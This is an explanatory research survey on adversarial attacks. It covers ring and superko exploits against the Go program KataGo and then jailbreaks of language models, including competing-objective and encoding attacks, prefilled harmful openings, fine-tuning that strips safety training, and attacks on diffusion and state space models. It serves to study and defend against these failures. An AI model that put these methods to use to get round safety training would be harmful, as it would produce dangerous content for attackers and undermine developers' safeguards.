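In the forum discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter imagined a similar cycle in Go. An attacker builds rings in the top left corner until the program learns to avoid them there, then moves to the top right. As the program learns to avoid rings in the top right, it forgets how to avoid them in the top left, so the attacker can eventually go back.

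Cycling of this kind probably doesn't explain how KataGo got its weakness. If it did, the weakness should come and go during self-play. But in the transformer and convolutional networks that Tseng and colleagues trained, it appeared early and stayed, which is more consistent with examples missing from the training data.

### Starting some games with a ring on the board

Developers can add examples that are missing from a program's training. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Wu later added positions that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo was still trained to win, and its networks were still convolutional.

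The change worked against the original attacker, which had won every game against KataGo playing without search. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack's project website, reports that by May 2023 KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against this attacker, again without search. Researchers then trained new attackers, each starting from an earlier one.

| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins |
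|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | Retrained against this network | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Same ring attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Ring attacker from the December tests | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | "Gift" attacker | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | New ring attacker | 4,096 | 75% |
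| May 2024 | New ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both of the attackers that had beaten the December network to the training data. Those attackers then won only 3% and 0% of their games. But another ring attacker won 56% of its games at 65,536 visits, far above the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues consider the December network superhuman.

The new ring attacker also won 35% of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits, more than the attacker trained against that network did. The weakness it used was therefore probably present but unnoticed before Wu added the February positions.

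The successful rings differed between attackers. The attacker that beat the May 2023 network moved its ring from the corner to the middle of one side. The one that beat the December network nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the added positions had left it with fewer shapes that worked. The latest attacker built a larger, oblong ring.

Training the attackers took much less computation than training KataGo. The retrained ring attackers used 9% to 13% as much as the networks they beat, counting all their earlier training, and the gift attacker used 6%. The last ring attacker trained for 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network, less than 1% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train that network. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training it.

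People can also carry out these attacks, although the defended networks were harder to beat. *Positional adversarial training*, also on the project website, reports that a Go expert needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits with the December ring attack. With the larger ring, the expert beat the same network at 4,096 visits on the third try.

### The gift attack

Unlike attacks that use rings, the gift attack exploits positional superko, a rule forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

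1. The attacker leaves a group of its own stones inside KataGo's territory. With correct play, KataGo will eventually capture it.
2. KataGo has a single stone next to this group and, for no good reason, adds a second one.
3. The attacker captures both stones by playing one.
4. KataGo would like to capture that stone in return, but this would recreate the position before step 2, so superko forbids it.
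5. The attacker uses the extra time to complete a second eye, and the group that should have died is now safe.

*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. Similar offers at moves 344 and 366 saved two of the attacker's groups, and KataGo lost the game as a result.

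KataGo could have avoided the mistake without understanding the rule, because the gift gains nothing even when superko doesn't apply. The network also receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. Wu found that its predictions in these positions stayed the same when the superko rule changed.

According to Wu, the network makes this mistake because the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The shape involved in the gift is fairly common in ordinary games, where the moves usually come in a different order and the gift does no harm. The network has probably learned that the shape is safe and treats it that way even in the rare cases where it isn't. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the positions too.

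The mistake takes only two or three moves to play out, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects errors about rings. The attacker did much worse when KataGo searched more. The human expert's gift attack worked only when KataGo examined a single position per move, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

### Why more examples have not been enough

Wu attributes both weaknesses to shortcuts the network has learned that work in nearly all of its training games. For rings, one such shortcut may be the faulty way of counting liberties described earlier. Wu gives another example in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview. Players often judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false, meaning the opponent can eventually force its owner to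 fill it. But a group that loops back on itself can survive with two eyes that look false by this test.

Wu argues that rings vary too much for a modest number of examples to correct the network, as they might if it made only one kind of mistake about rings. Rings differ in size and in whether they have an eye, and the group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The surrounding groups have different numbers of liberties, some of them shared, and several groups may be racing to capture one another at once. These features can combine in an enormous number of ways.

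Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces many of them. The network does not generalize well enough from those races to rings. An attacker needs only one combination that the network gets wrong, and once it has a winning method it has little reason to look for others. Wu therefore thinks the particular shape an attacker settles on is largely a matter of chance.

Wu says in the interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". People usually grasp the idea after a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of many variations.

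This comparison with people limits how much the training data can explain, because rings are rare in human games too. The lack of examples explains why ordinary training doesn't correct the error, but not why the network needs so many examples once developers add them. That depends on how the network generalises (its inductive bias), which the architecture and the optimiser may both affect.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

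Wu added positions by hand, and they made up well under 1% of games. Tseng and colleagues automated the process and used far more attack games. They began with the June 2022 KataGo network, which had not trained on added ring positions, and the original ring attacker. They then repeated two steps:

1. Train KataGo further, with 18% of games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the other 82% against itself. Stop when its win rate against that attacker levels off.
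2. Train the attacker further against the new version of KataGo. Stop when it wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it has used up its computation budget.

In every round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. After nine rounds, the final version also beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. The last attacker, trained against this final version, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

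The final version of KataGo retained what it had learned in earlier rounds, whereas in a rock-paper-scissors cycle it would have lost it. Its training data still included games from every previous round. The attackers usually beat older versions of KataGo as well as the latest one. Both sides were improving, and some attacks still worked after nine rounds.

All nine attackers used rings, with differences that people find minor. The second attacker built a very large group inside the ring, and those in rounds four to six built small ones. The last attacker kept the inner group close to the smallest possible size. An amateur can counter all of these attacks by capturing the inner group in time.

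The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. When both sides used 4,096 visits, the June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final version. A perfect player would be both strong and robust, but training is limited, and using part of it to counter one attack can make a network somewhat weaker elsewhere.

### Two attackers trained separately

The last attacker was built on the eight before it, so its success might have depended on that earlier training. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another attacker directly against the final version of KataGo. They started it from an early checkpoint that did not yet use rings and gave it no access to the versions from earlier rounds.

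This attacker also found a ring attack. The attacker lets KataGo connect parts of a large ring with a shape that is normally strong, then threatens to split one of the connections. KataGo fills the gap, which removes the ring's last spare liberty, and loses the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have captured one of several exposed enemy stones instead. The attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A second attacker, which started from the original ring attacker, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

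More search is therefore a good defence against these two attackers. But the last attacker from the nine rounds still works at high visits, even though its training never went beyond 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues can't say which attacks will keep working as KataGo searches more. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits, so an attacker that has stopped improving is weak evidence of robustness.

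The table gives the computation for each side. The attackers' totals include the earlier attackers from which they started.

| Training | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| KataGo before the nine rounds | 21,681 |
| KataGo's nine rounds of defence | 282 |
| The attacker's nine rounds | 5,114 |
| Last attacker, in total | 7,337 |
| Separate attacker, from the early checkpoint | 1,401 |
| Separate attacker, from the original ring attacker | 2,434 |

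Learning to beat a known attacker took little computation. KataGo's defence took between 8 and 85 GPU-days per round, while the attacker's training took between 238 and 1,195, or 18 times as much in total. But a developer who defends a program this way needs computation for both sides, because someone must find an attack before the program can learn from it. The final version took 28,296 GPU-days, including the first eight rounds of attack and the original attacker. The last attacker used 26% of that, and the first of the separate attackers used 5%.

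Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, and that this mainly requires faster ways to find attacks. Their experiment doesn't show how many attacks would be enough.

### Training against a population of opponents

Other methods are designed more directly to produce play that no opponent can exploit. One is to train the program against a population of opponents instead of only the latest copy of itself. In league training, which DeepMind used for the video game *StarCraft II*, this population includes older versions of the program and opponents trained to find its weaknesses.

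A related method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts with a small pool of strategies and measures how each one does against the others. It finds the mixture of these strategies that is hardest for any strategy in the pool to exploit, trains a new strategy to beat that mixture, adds it to the pool, and repeats the process.

In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO could start with rock alone and add paper as the best reply. Paper beats rock, so the best mixture of the two is pure paper, and PSRO adds scissors next. With all three in the pool, the best mixture uses each a third of the time. No new strategy can beat this mixture on average, so it is unexploitable and PSRO stops.

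In Go, finding the best reply is much harder. The attackers in the nine rounds were attempts to find such replies, and they used most of the computation. PSRO would also need a way to find ring attacks, and might need many of them in the pool. Tseng and colleagues consider PSRO promising for Go but did not test it.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of league training and PSRO in a fighting game. Nearly all the programs trained with two-player methods were harder to exploit than one trained as a single player. But a newly trained attacker eventually won more than half its games against every one of them, so none came close to unexploitable play. Human players could also beat the programs fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and using well-timed low kicks. This is the closest available parallel to the Go experiments, and the result is similar in that the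 population methods helped but new attackers still won.

### Regret minimisation and regularised learning

Poker programs have used a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. For each decision, the program calculates how much better it would have done by choosing each of the other actions. These differences are called regrets, and the program gradually chooses actions with high total regret more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy over training approaches an unexploitable one.

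"Counterfactual" means that the program weights each decision as if it had tried to reach that point, however rarely it actually goes there. A weakness therefore doesn't disappear from training just because the program's own strategy avoids it. The full calculation goes through every decision in the game, which is impossible for Go, so a Go version would have to approximate it and might miss rare positions again.

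A program trained with regret minimisation has beaten professional poker players. This shows great strength but doesn't measure exploitability, since KataGo also beats professionals and is still exploitable. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in very small poker games, but in large ones they need to train or construct an attacker, as in Go.

Regularised learning addresses the cycling in rock-paper-scissors. It adds a penalty when the program's strategy moves away from a reference strategy, which makes play converge instead of cycling. A fixed reference would bias the final strategy towards it, so DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, resets its reference to the current strategy at regular intervals. Stratego has hidden pieces and a game tree that Tseng and colleagues describe as 10^175 times larger than Go's, so the method can work in very large games.

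Savcı studied a variant in which the reference is a running average of the program's past strategies. In its simplest form, each update ends by moving the strategy a fixed fraction of the way (2% by default) towards that average. Savcı proved that this can make strategies converge instead of circling endlessly when they start close to an unexploitable strategy, but there is still no proof for arbitrary starting points.

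Savcı also tested these methods in small games, including Connect Four and Othello, by freezing each trained program and training a new opponent to exploit it. Programs with a moving reference were much more robust than those with a fixed reference or no reference. But an outdated reference can pull a program back towards an easily exploited strategy. At one commonly used setting, this happened in 10 of 40 training runs when the reference was reset periodically and in none of 40 when it was a running average. Over the full range of settings, the two versions failed about equally often.

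The running average helped only in games where ordinary self-play goes in cycles. KataGo's weakness with rings in Go seems to come more from a lack of examples than from cycling, and a penalty that stops cycling wouldn't necessarily create more games with rings.

Tseng and colleagues mention regret minimisation and DeepNash as possible alternatives, but they attacked only KataGo and programs trained in much the same way. Savcı's tests didn't include Stratego. So neither study shows whether an attacker with a few percent of DeepNash's training computation could beat it, or whether a Go program trained by one of these methods would resist ring attacks.

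### When the attacker removes legal moves

Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied a different kind of attack on game-playing programs. The attacker watches the game and removes some of the program's legal moves before the program chooses, rather than playing against it. In most of the experiments, the attacker removed moves during both further training and testing.

Kujur tested five learning algorithms, mostly on small versions of poker. Q-learning and DQN estimate the value of each move, while PPO directly adjusts how often the program plays each move. The other two, NFSP and a version of it that uses neural networks, learn the best reply and also keep an average of past strategies, which is meant to make them harder to exploit. The table shows average winnings per hand. Leduc is a poker game with six cards, and Leduc-5 is a version with ten.

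| Algorithm | Game | All moves allowed | Attacker removes moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Leduc | +0.05 | −3.50 |
| PPO | Leduc | −0.08 | −3.32 |
| NFSP | Leduc | −0.01 | −1.58 |
| DQN | Leduc | −0.10 | −2.57 |
| Neural NFSP | Leduc-5 | −0.13 | −1.89 |

Kujur concludes that the vulnerability doesn't depend on the algorithm. All five algorithms lost heavily, but NFSP lost less than half as much as Q-learning and PPO in the same game, so the algorithm seems to affect the size of the loss. The choice of moves to remove also mattered, since in Leduc a trained attacker caused about twice the loss of one that removed moves at random in the same number of situations.

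This attack differs from those on KataGo because it changes the rules for one player. Suppose an attacker removes paper from one player's choices in rock-paper-scissors. That player's best strategy is to play rock two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. An opponent who always plays rock then wins a third of the games and draws the rest, and no other strategy does better on average, so the restricted player loses more games than it wins even with perfect play.

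Kujur found that training for longer with moves missing did not help the programs recover. In Leduc, Q-learning lost 0.58 per hand when the attacker removed moves only during testing, but 2.65 when training continued under the attack. During that training, the opponent could also learn to exploit the missing moves. These losses combine the program's mistakes with the disadvantage built into the altered game, so they don't measure exploitability in the original game.

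Kujur did not test PSRO or regret minimisation, but argues that a population of strategies can't replace missing moves and that regret minimisation would have to be run again on the altered game.

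## Size, safety training and model type in language models

Developers publish families of language models that share a design but differ widely in size, so researchers can test whether bigger networks are harder to fool. They can also change a model's safety training while keeping the network the same. Comparisons between different types of language model are newer and less well matched.

### Size without safety training

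Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked two such families in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The Pythia models they used have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights, and all learned from the same 300 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). They also used models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights from Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family.

The researchers gave each model a new output layer and trained it on 20,000 examples of a classification task. The six tasks were detecting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, picking the more helpful of two replies, picking the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match, and deciding which of two words is longer. Pythia models did all six and Qwen2.5 models did the first four. A seventh task tested whether versions of Qwen2.5 with safety training refused harmful requests.

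Classification suits this question because even very small models can do most of the tasks. Before any attack, the lowest accuracy on spam was 98.0% for the smallest Pythia model and 99.0% for the largest. The attacks added a short string of text to the input. This string was chosen at random, using gradients, or by a gradient-free search.

The effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the gradient-based attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam, and showed no clear trend on helpfulness.

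Results were more consistent on the refusal task, where every increase in model size made the attack less successful. Howe and colleagues think this is because these models had already been through safety training, and larger models learn more from each example. The smallest model also did poorly without an attack, refusing only 55.6% of the harmful requests.

In every model family, attacks became steadily more effective as the attacker used more computation. Larger Pythia models took more attack steps to fool than smaller ones, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Each step requires more computation on a larger model, because the attacker has to run the model to see whether a change helps. A larger model can therefore take more computation to attack even if it takes no more steps to fool.

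### Size with adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against the gradient-based attack. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added these to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

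Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computation, because each round used more. Models that were more robust at the start stayed more robust, but the gap did not widen.

The training attacks always added text at the end of the input. When an attacker put the text 90% of the way through the input, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness on spam, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the text came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. Larger size therefore helped the protection carry over to a slightly different attack, but not to a very different one. Adversarially trained image classifiers also resist the kind of change used in training better than other kinds.

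### The offence-defence slope

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model size lie roughly along a line. If the line has slope s, then

attacker's cost = k × (defender's cost)^s,

where k is a constant for that model size. When the defender doubles its spending, the attacker has to multiply its own by 2^s to keep the same success rate. At a slope of 1, the attacker also has to double its spending. At a slope of 0.5, which is only an illustration, it needs 1.4 times as much, and a thousandfold increase in defence requires only a 32-fold increase in attack.

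Attackers had the advantage in the sense that the measured slope was below 1 at every size. The slope was even lower when the attacker used a method or a position in the text that the training had not covered.

The slope describes how the compute needed for attack and defense grows, but doesn't show which side uses more in total. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker's figure covers an attack on a single input. An attacker with many targets needs that compute for each one, but someone who needs only one harmful answer might use it just once.

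Larger models also gave the defender an advantage, because attacking them took more compute for the same amount of defence compute. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation from classifiers under one kind of defence, and Howe and colleagues did not measure how attack compute rises with defence compute for models that write whole answers.

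In the study, changing the training examples made models of every size much more robust, while changing only the size sometimes had no effect. The models in each family have the same basic design, so the study can't show whether another design would be more robust.

### Competing goals

Safety training leaves vulnerabilities that may have little to do with the network's architecture. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons it fails. The first is that developers train a model for several goals that can conflict. Pretraining, the main training on large amounts of text, rewards likely continuations. Later training rewards following instructions and refusing harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean breaking a harmless-looking instruction or producing a very unlikely continuation.

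The conflict between safety and other training goals comes partly from the loss function. The training method behind GPT-4 built on an earlier one whose loss penalised the model for moving away from its pretrained version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. The model could therefore lower its loss during safety training by giving up some safety for better performance on the other terms.

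Wei and colleagues tested the explanation by pairing attacks with controls. One attack added instructions about wording that are hard to follow while refusing, and its control reversed those instructions. Another told the model to start its answer with words that are unlikely to lead into a refusal, and its control specified a neutral opening. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to 32 requests, half of which OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4.

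| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Wording instructions that conflict with refusal | 25% | 16% |
| The same instructions reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Opening that conflicts with refusal | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral opening | 6% | 0% |
| Request in an unusual encoding | 34% | 38% |

The first pair supports the explanation for both models. The second pair supports it only for GPT-4, where the difference is seven requests versus two. The controls show that the content of the instructions matters, since simply adding instructions was not enough. They don't prove that competing goals are the reason, because the second explanation could also apply: instructions that conflict with refusal may be rare in safety training.

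### Safety training that covers too little

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to understand requests in an unusual form without learning to refuse them. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation. This gap in safety training resembles the lack of large rings in KataGo's self-play games.

The last row of the table tests this explanation. Encoding the request raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 3% to 34%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of the encoded requests because it couldn't follow encoded instructions, even harmless ones. Its response was unclear in 91% of cases. GPT-4 could follow encoded instructions, but its safety training didn't fully cover that ability.

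This is one way a larger model can be more vulnerable. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was easier to fool with role-play than GPT-4. One such attack succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of the time against GPT-4. The two models also differ in ways other than size, including how much safety training they had.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone won't resolve the conflict between goals or the gap in safety training's coverage. The conflict is in the training objective, so it remains when the network grows. The gap can widen, because each new ability gives attackers another way to make a request. A separate filter that is less capable than the model it protects has the same problem, since it may not be able to interpret a request that the model can.

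Training Claude v1.3 against one family of attacks did not protect it from others. The model appeared to have been trained against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed, but at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded for each of the 32 requests. On a further 317 requests, at least one of three attacks got a harmful answer from GPT-4 96% of the time and from Claude 99% of the time.

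Combinations of simple attacks were the most effective, and the best one succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests to GPT-4. The coverage explanation predicts this, because a combination is further from anything in the safety training than its parts are. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also presents combined attacks as support for this explanation, using techniques that a model resists one at a time. But combinations can also create conflicts between goals, so their success doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

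Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, and they describe their evidence as indirect. A developer can train models that differ only in their safety training, as OpenAI did in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Its two models had the same architecture, pretraining data and other training, but one was trained with refusal-oriented objectives and the other with objectives that focus on whether the output is safe. Running newly developed attacks against both models in such a pair would directly measure how the safety objective affects vulnerability.

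### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write an answer one token at a time, from left to right, and base each token on everything before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer. Suppose that before safety training a model has a 50% chance of starting an answer to a harmful request with a compliant word, and a 90% chance of continuing harmfully after it. The chance of a harmful answer that starts this way is

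0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

If safety training lowers the chance that a model's first word starts a harmful answer to 0.1%, but leaves the chance that it then continues at 90%, the overall chance of a harmful answer falls to 0.09%. The model seems safe in ordinary tests, but if an attacker gets it past the first word, the chance of a harmful answer is still 90%.

Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful requests to compare versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with and without safety training. The safety-trained Llama began its answer with one of two standard refusal phrases 96.1% of the time.

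When models without safety training had to continue an answer that began with a short refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. These models had already learned in pretraining that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by changing how answers begin.

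The researchers then compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model with those of the original at each position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most in the first few tokens and much less afterwards. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, compared with 57.0% when they supplied 40 tokens.

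The likely reason is that training examples rarely show an answer that starts out harmful and then corrects itself. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards for its own answers, and once those answers reliably begin with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

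### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues filled this gap without changing the network's architecture. They trained the safety-trained Llama further on 256 harmful requests. The model had to refuse from the start half the time, and after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer the rest of the time. To keep the model useful, they also included harmless requests with its own earlier answers.

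| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text added by a gradient-based attack, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Text added by a gradient-based attack, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed settings for choosing tokens, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed settings for choosing tokens, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

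The training made the model only slightly less useful. On a standard test, its answers won 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model's, down from 51.8%. The same network was much better at avoiding the original failures after a small change in its training examples, which is strong evidence that the architecture alone did not cause them.

After this training, the gradient-based attack was the most successful of the three. It still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests, even though it is designed only to produce a compliant opening. The training makes the rest of the answer depend less on the opening, so an attack built for this model might target a later part of the answer.

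The first few tokens of an answer also matter when someone retrains the model. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama's share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues repeated this kind of training with a loss that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, 4.6% of answers were harmful, compared with 88.9% under the usual loss. A company that lets customers retrain its models could use such a loss, but it couldn't make an attacker who has the weights use it.

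### Why ordinary training stops at the opening

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that gradient descent would concentrate on the opening even when every training example is a complete refusal, so missing examples may not be the whole reason. The usual loss for a token is −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct token. The gradient that raises this token's score has size 1 − p. This size is 0.98 if the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, but only 0.01 if it gives a later word a probability of 0.99 because the refusal is already under way.

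Lyu and colleagues proved a general version. If the original model gives each later token of the training answer a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is at most a constant times √(2ε) when safety training begins. When ε is small, training therefore tends to change little after the opening.

Real models meet this condition only loosely. In two Llama models without safety training, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. At that value, the gradient on the token's score is still half its maximum. The theorem explains why the opening changes most, but it is probably only part of the reason later positions change so little.

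Safety training that extends further into the answer may still leave weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a long refusal can make the rest of the answer harmful. They suggest searching for the partial answer that the current model is most likely to continue harmfully, then training the model to refuse from that point. Adversarial training in vision has the same structure. A simplified version of their method improved resistance to such insertions and remained competitive against several other attacks.

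Other training methods have moved the effect of safety training deeper into the model's output. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Across three models, suppression between positions 20 and 100 averaged 9.0 with its staged method and 3.3 with a standard one. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports on a model that learns to write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer. Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision. But overwriting the decision could still make the answer safer or less safe, so the model would remain vulnerable to an attacker who could change it.

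A model may even have the information it needs to stop partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers insert the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn and measure the model's internal state there, harmful content becomes easier to distinguish from harmless content as a harmful answer gets longer. Safety training had evidently not taught the model to act on this information mid-answer.

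*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) goes further and attributes shallow safety training to autoregressive training itself, regardless of the safety method used afterwards. This claim is hard to classify as about the objective or the architecture, because left-to-right prediction is part of both the loss and the model's design, which lets each position draw only on earlier ones. Language models that don't write from left to right provide a way to test the claim.

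### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks. At each step, it predicts a token for every blank and keeps some of the predictions, in any order, until no blanks are left. The two main public examples, LLaDA and Dream, still use transformer layers, but unlike autoregressive models, they let each position draw on text on both sides and are trained to fill in blanks.

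Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, tested whether these models also have shallow safety training. When the safety-trained versions refused, the typical refusal words appeared mostly within the first 8% of steps and the first 8% of positions. The researchers then put a short refusal or compliant phrase into the blank answer before generation began. The table gives the share of answers that were harmful when the phrase was at the start and when it was three-quarters of the way through.

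| Model | Nothing inserted | Refusal at start | Refusal at three-quarters | Compliance at start | Compliance at three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA without safety training | 86.3% | 7.7% | 41.9% | 94.6% | 88.8% |
| LLaDA with safety training | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 93.9% | 29.7% |
| Dream without safety training | 66.5% | 10.9% | 60.4% | 93.3% | 70.3% |
| Dream with safety training | 1.9% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 74.1% | 5.1% |

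Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which a few words at the start of the answer made a model without safety training mostly safe and a safety-trained model mostly unsafe. In LLaDA, a compliant phrase had a large effect even when it was placed late in the answer, so early generation steps matter as well as early positions.

Wang, Shi and colleagues also found that in at least 96% of unsafe answers, refusal words had appeared among the model's predictions at some stage, but the model had kept those words in only about 2% to 4% of cases. Keeping a persistent refusal prediction as soon as it appeared made both models safer without further training.

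These results count against the idea that safety training is shallow only in models that generate text from left to right. Similarly, in the Go experiment, a transformer had a weakness that people had blamed on convolutions. Left-to-right generation could still make the problem worse. The study included no autoregressive model with the same data and safety training, so its results don't establish whether diffusion models are more or less fragile than autoregressive ones.

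He, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* that diffusion gives some protection. A gradient-based attack designed for autoregressive models succeeded on 16% of harmful requests to LLaDA-1.5, compared with about 50% for the autoregressive Llama-3-8B. Compliant words often appeared in the early steps, but later steps replaced them with a refusal. In the experiments by Wang, Shi and colleagues, the inserted words stayed fixed, so later steps could not correct them.

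The comparison is poorly matched because the Llama figure comes from a different paper and the two models differ in pretraining and safety training. He and colleagues also made LLaDA-1.5 write from left to right for this test, which removed part of what distinguishes it. Their other comparison is with GPT-4o, a commercial model that differs in even more ways.

The protection also failed against another kind of attack, which places the request inside a larger, harmless-looking task. This attack succeeded on 86% and 87% of the requests to LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, and it produced unsafe answers to 5 of 10 requests in a small manual test of Google's Gemini Diffusion. Two older automated attacks succeeded on only 12% to 18% of the requests to the two LLaDA models. The older attacks therefore did badly partly because they suited a different type of model, much as the original ring attacker did badly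 against the Go transformer until researchers retrained the attacker.

The same attack succeeded on only 33% of the requests to Dream, more than 50 percentage points lower than for the other diffusion model, which is of similar size. Their training differed, which may matter more here than how they generate text. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* that all current attacks on such models either disguise the request before generation begins or divert generation partway through.

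### State space models

A state space model reads text one token at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state. A transformer instead uses attention to look back at the earlier tokens themselves. In the simplest state space model, the state after token t is

x_t = A·x_(t−1) + B·u_t,

where u_t is the list of numbers that represents the token (its embedding), and A and B are tables of learned weights.

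*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) proposes using this structure to limit an attacker's influence by design. Suppose the state is a single number, B is 1, and the attacker can shift each u_t by up to 0.001. If A is 0.9, each step shrinks the earlier error by a tenth and adds at most 0.001, so the total error can never exceed 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01, however long the text is. If A is 1.1, the error grows at every step and can reach about 4.4 after 64 tokens.

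For larger states, the same bound holds when the absolute values in each row of A add up to less than 1. Thapliyal added a penalty to the loss that pushes the sums below this limit, and trained a small linear classifier to detect toxic comments. The share of correctly classified comments with a guaranteed answer rose from 41% to 59% when an attacker could shift each embedding value by 0.0001, and from 0.3% to 25.7% at a shift of 0.001.

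A bound on the error guarantees an answer only if the classifier's output is far enough from the decision boundary. Thapliyal notes that this distance depends on the training objective and the data. Béthune and colleagues found the same in image classifiers with limited sensitivity. The guarantee also covers only tiny changes, such as a shift of 0.0001, which is smaller than the effect of a typical typing error.

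Thapliyal then built a more complex detector for harmful prompts, using the token embeddings of Mamba-130M, a small state space language model. It caught every attack in a fixed set. Attackers who adapted to it by replacing words fooled it on 93% of direct harmful requests without access to its weights and 100% with access. The proof does not cover nonlinear detectors like this one or attacks that replace whole words. A simple linear classifier using the same embeddings detected harmful prompts at least as well, so the state space design did not improve detection.

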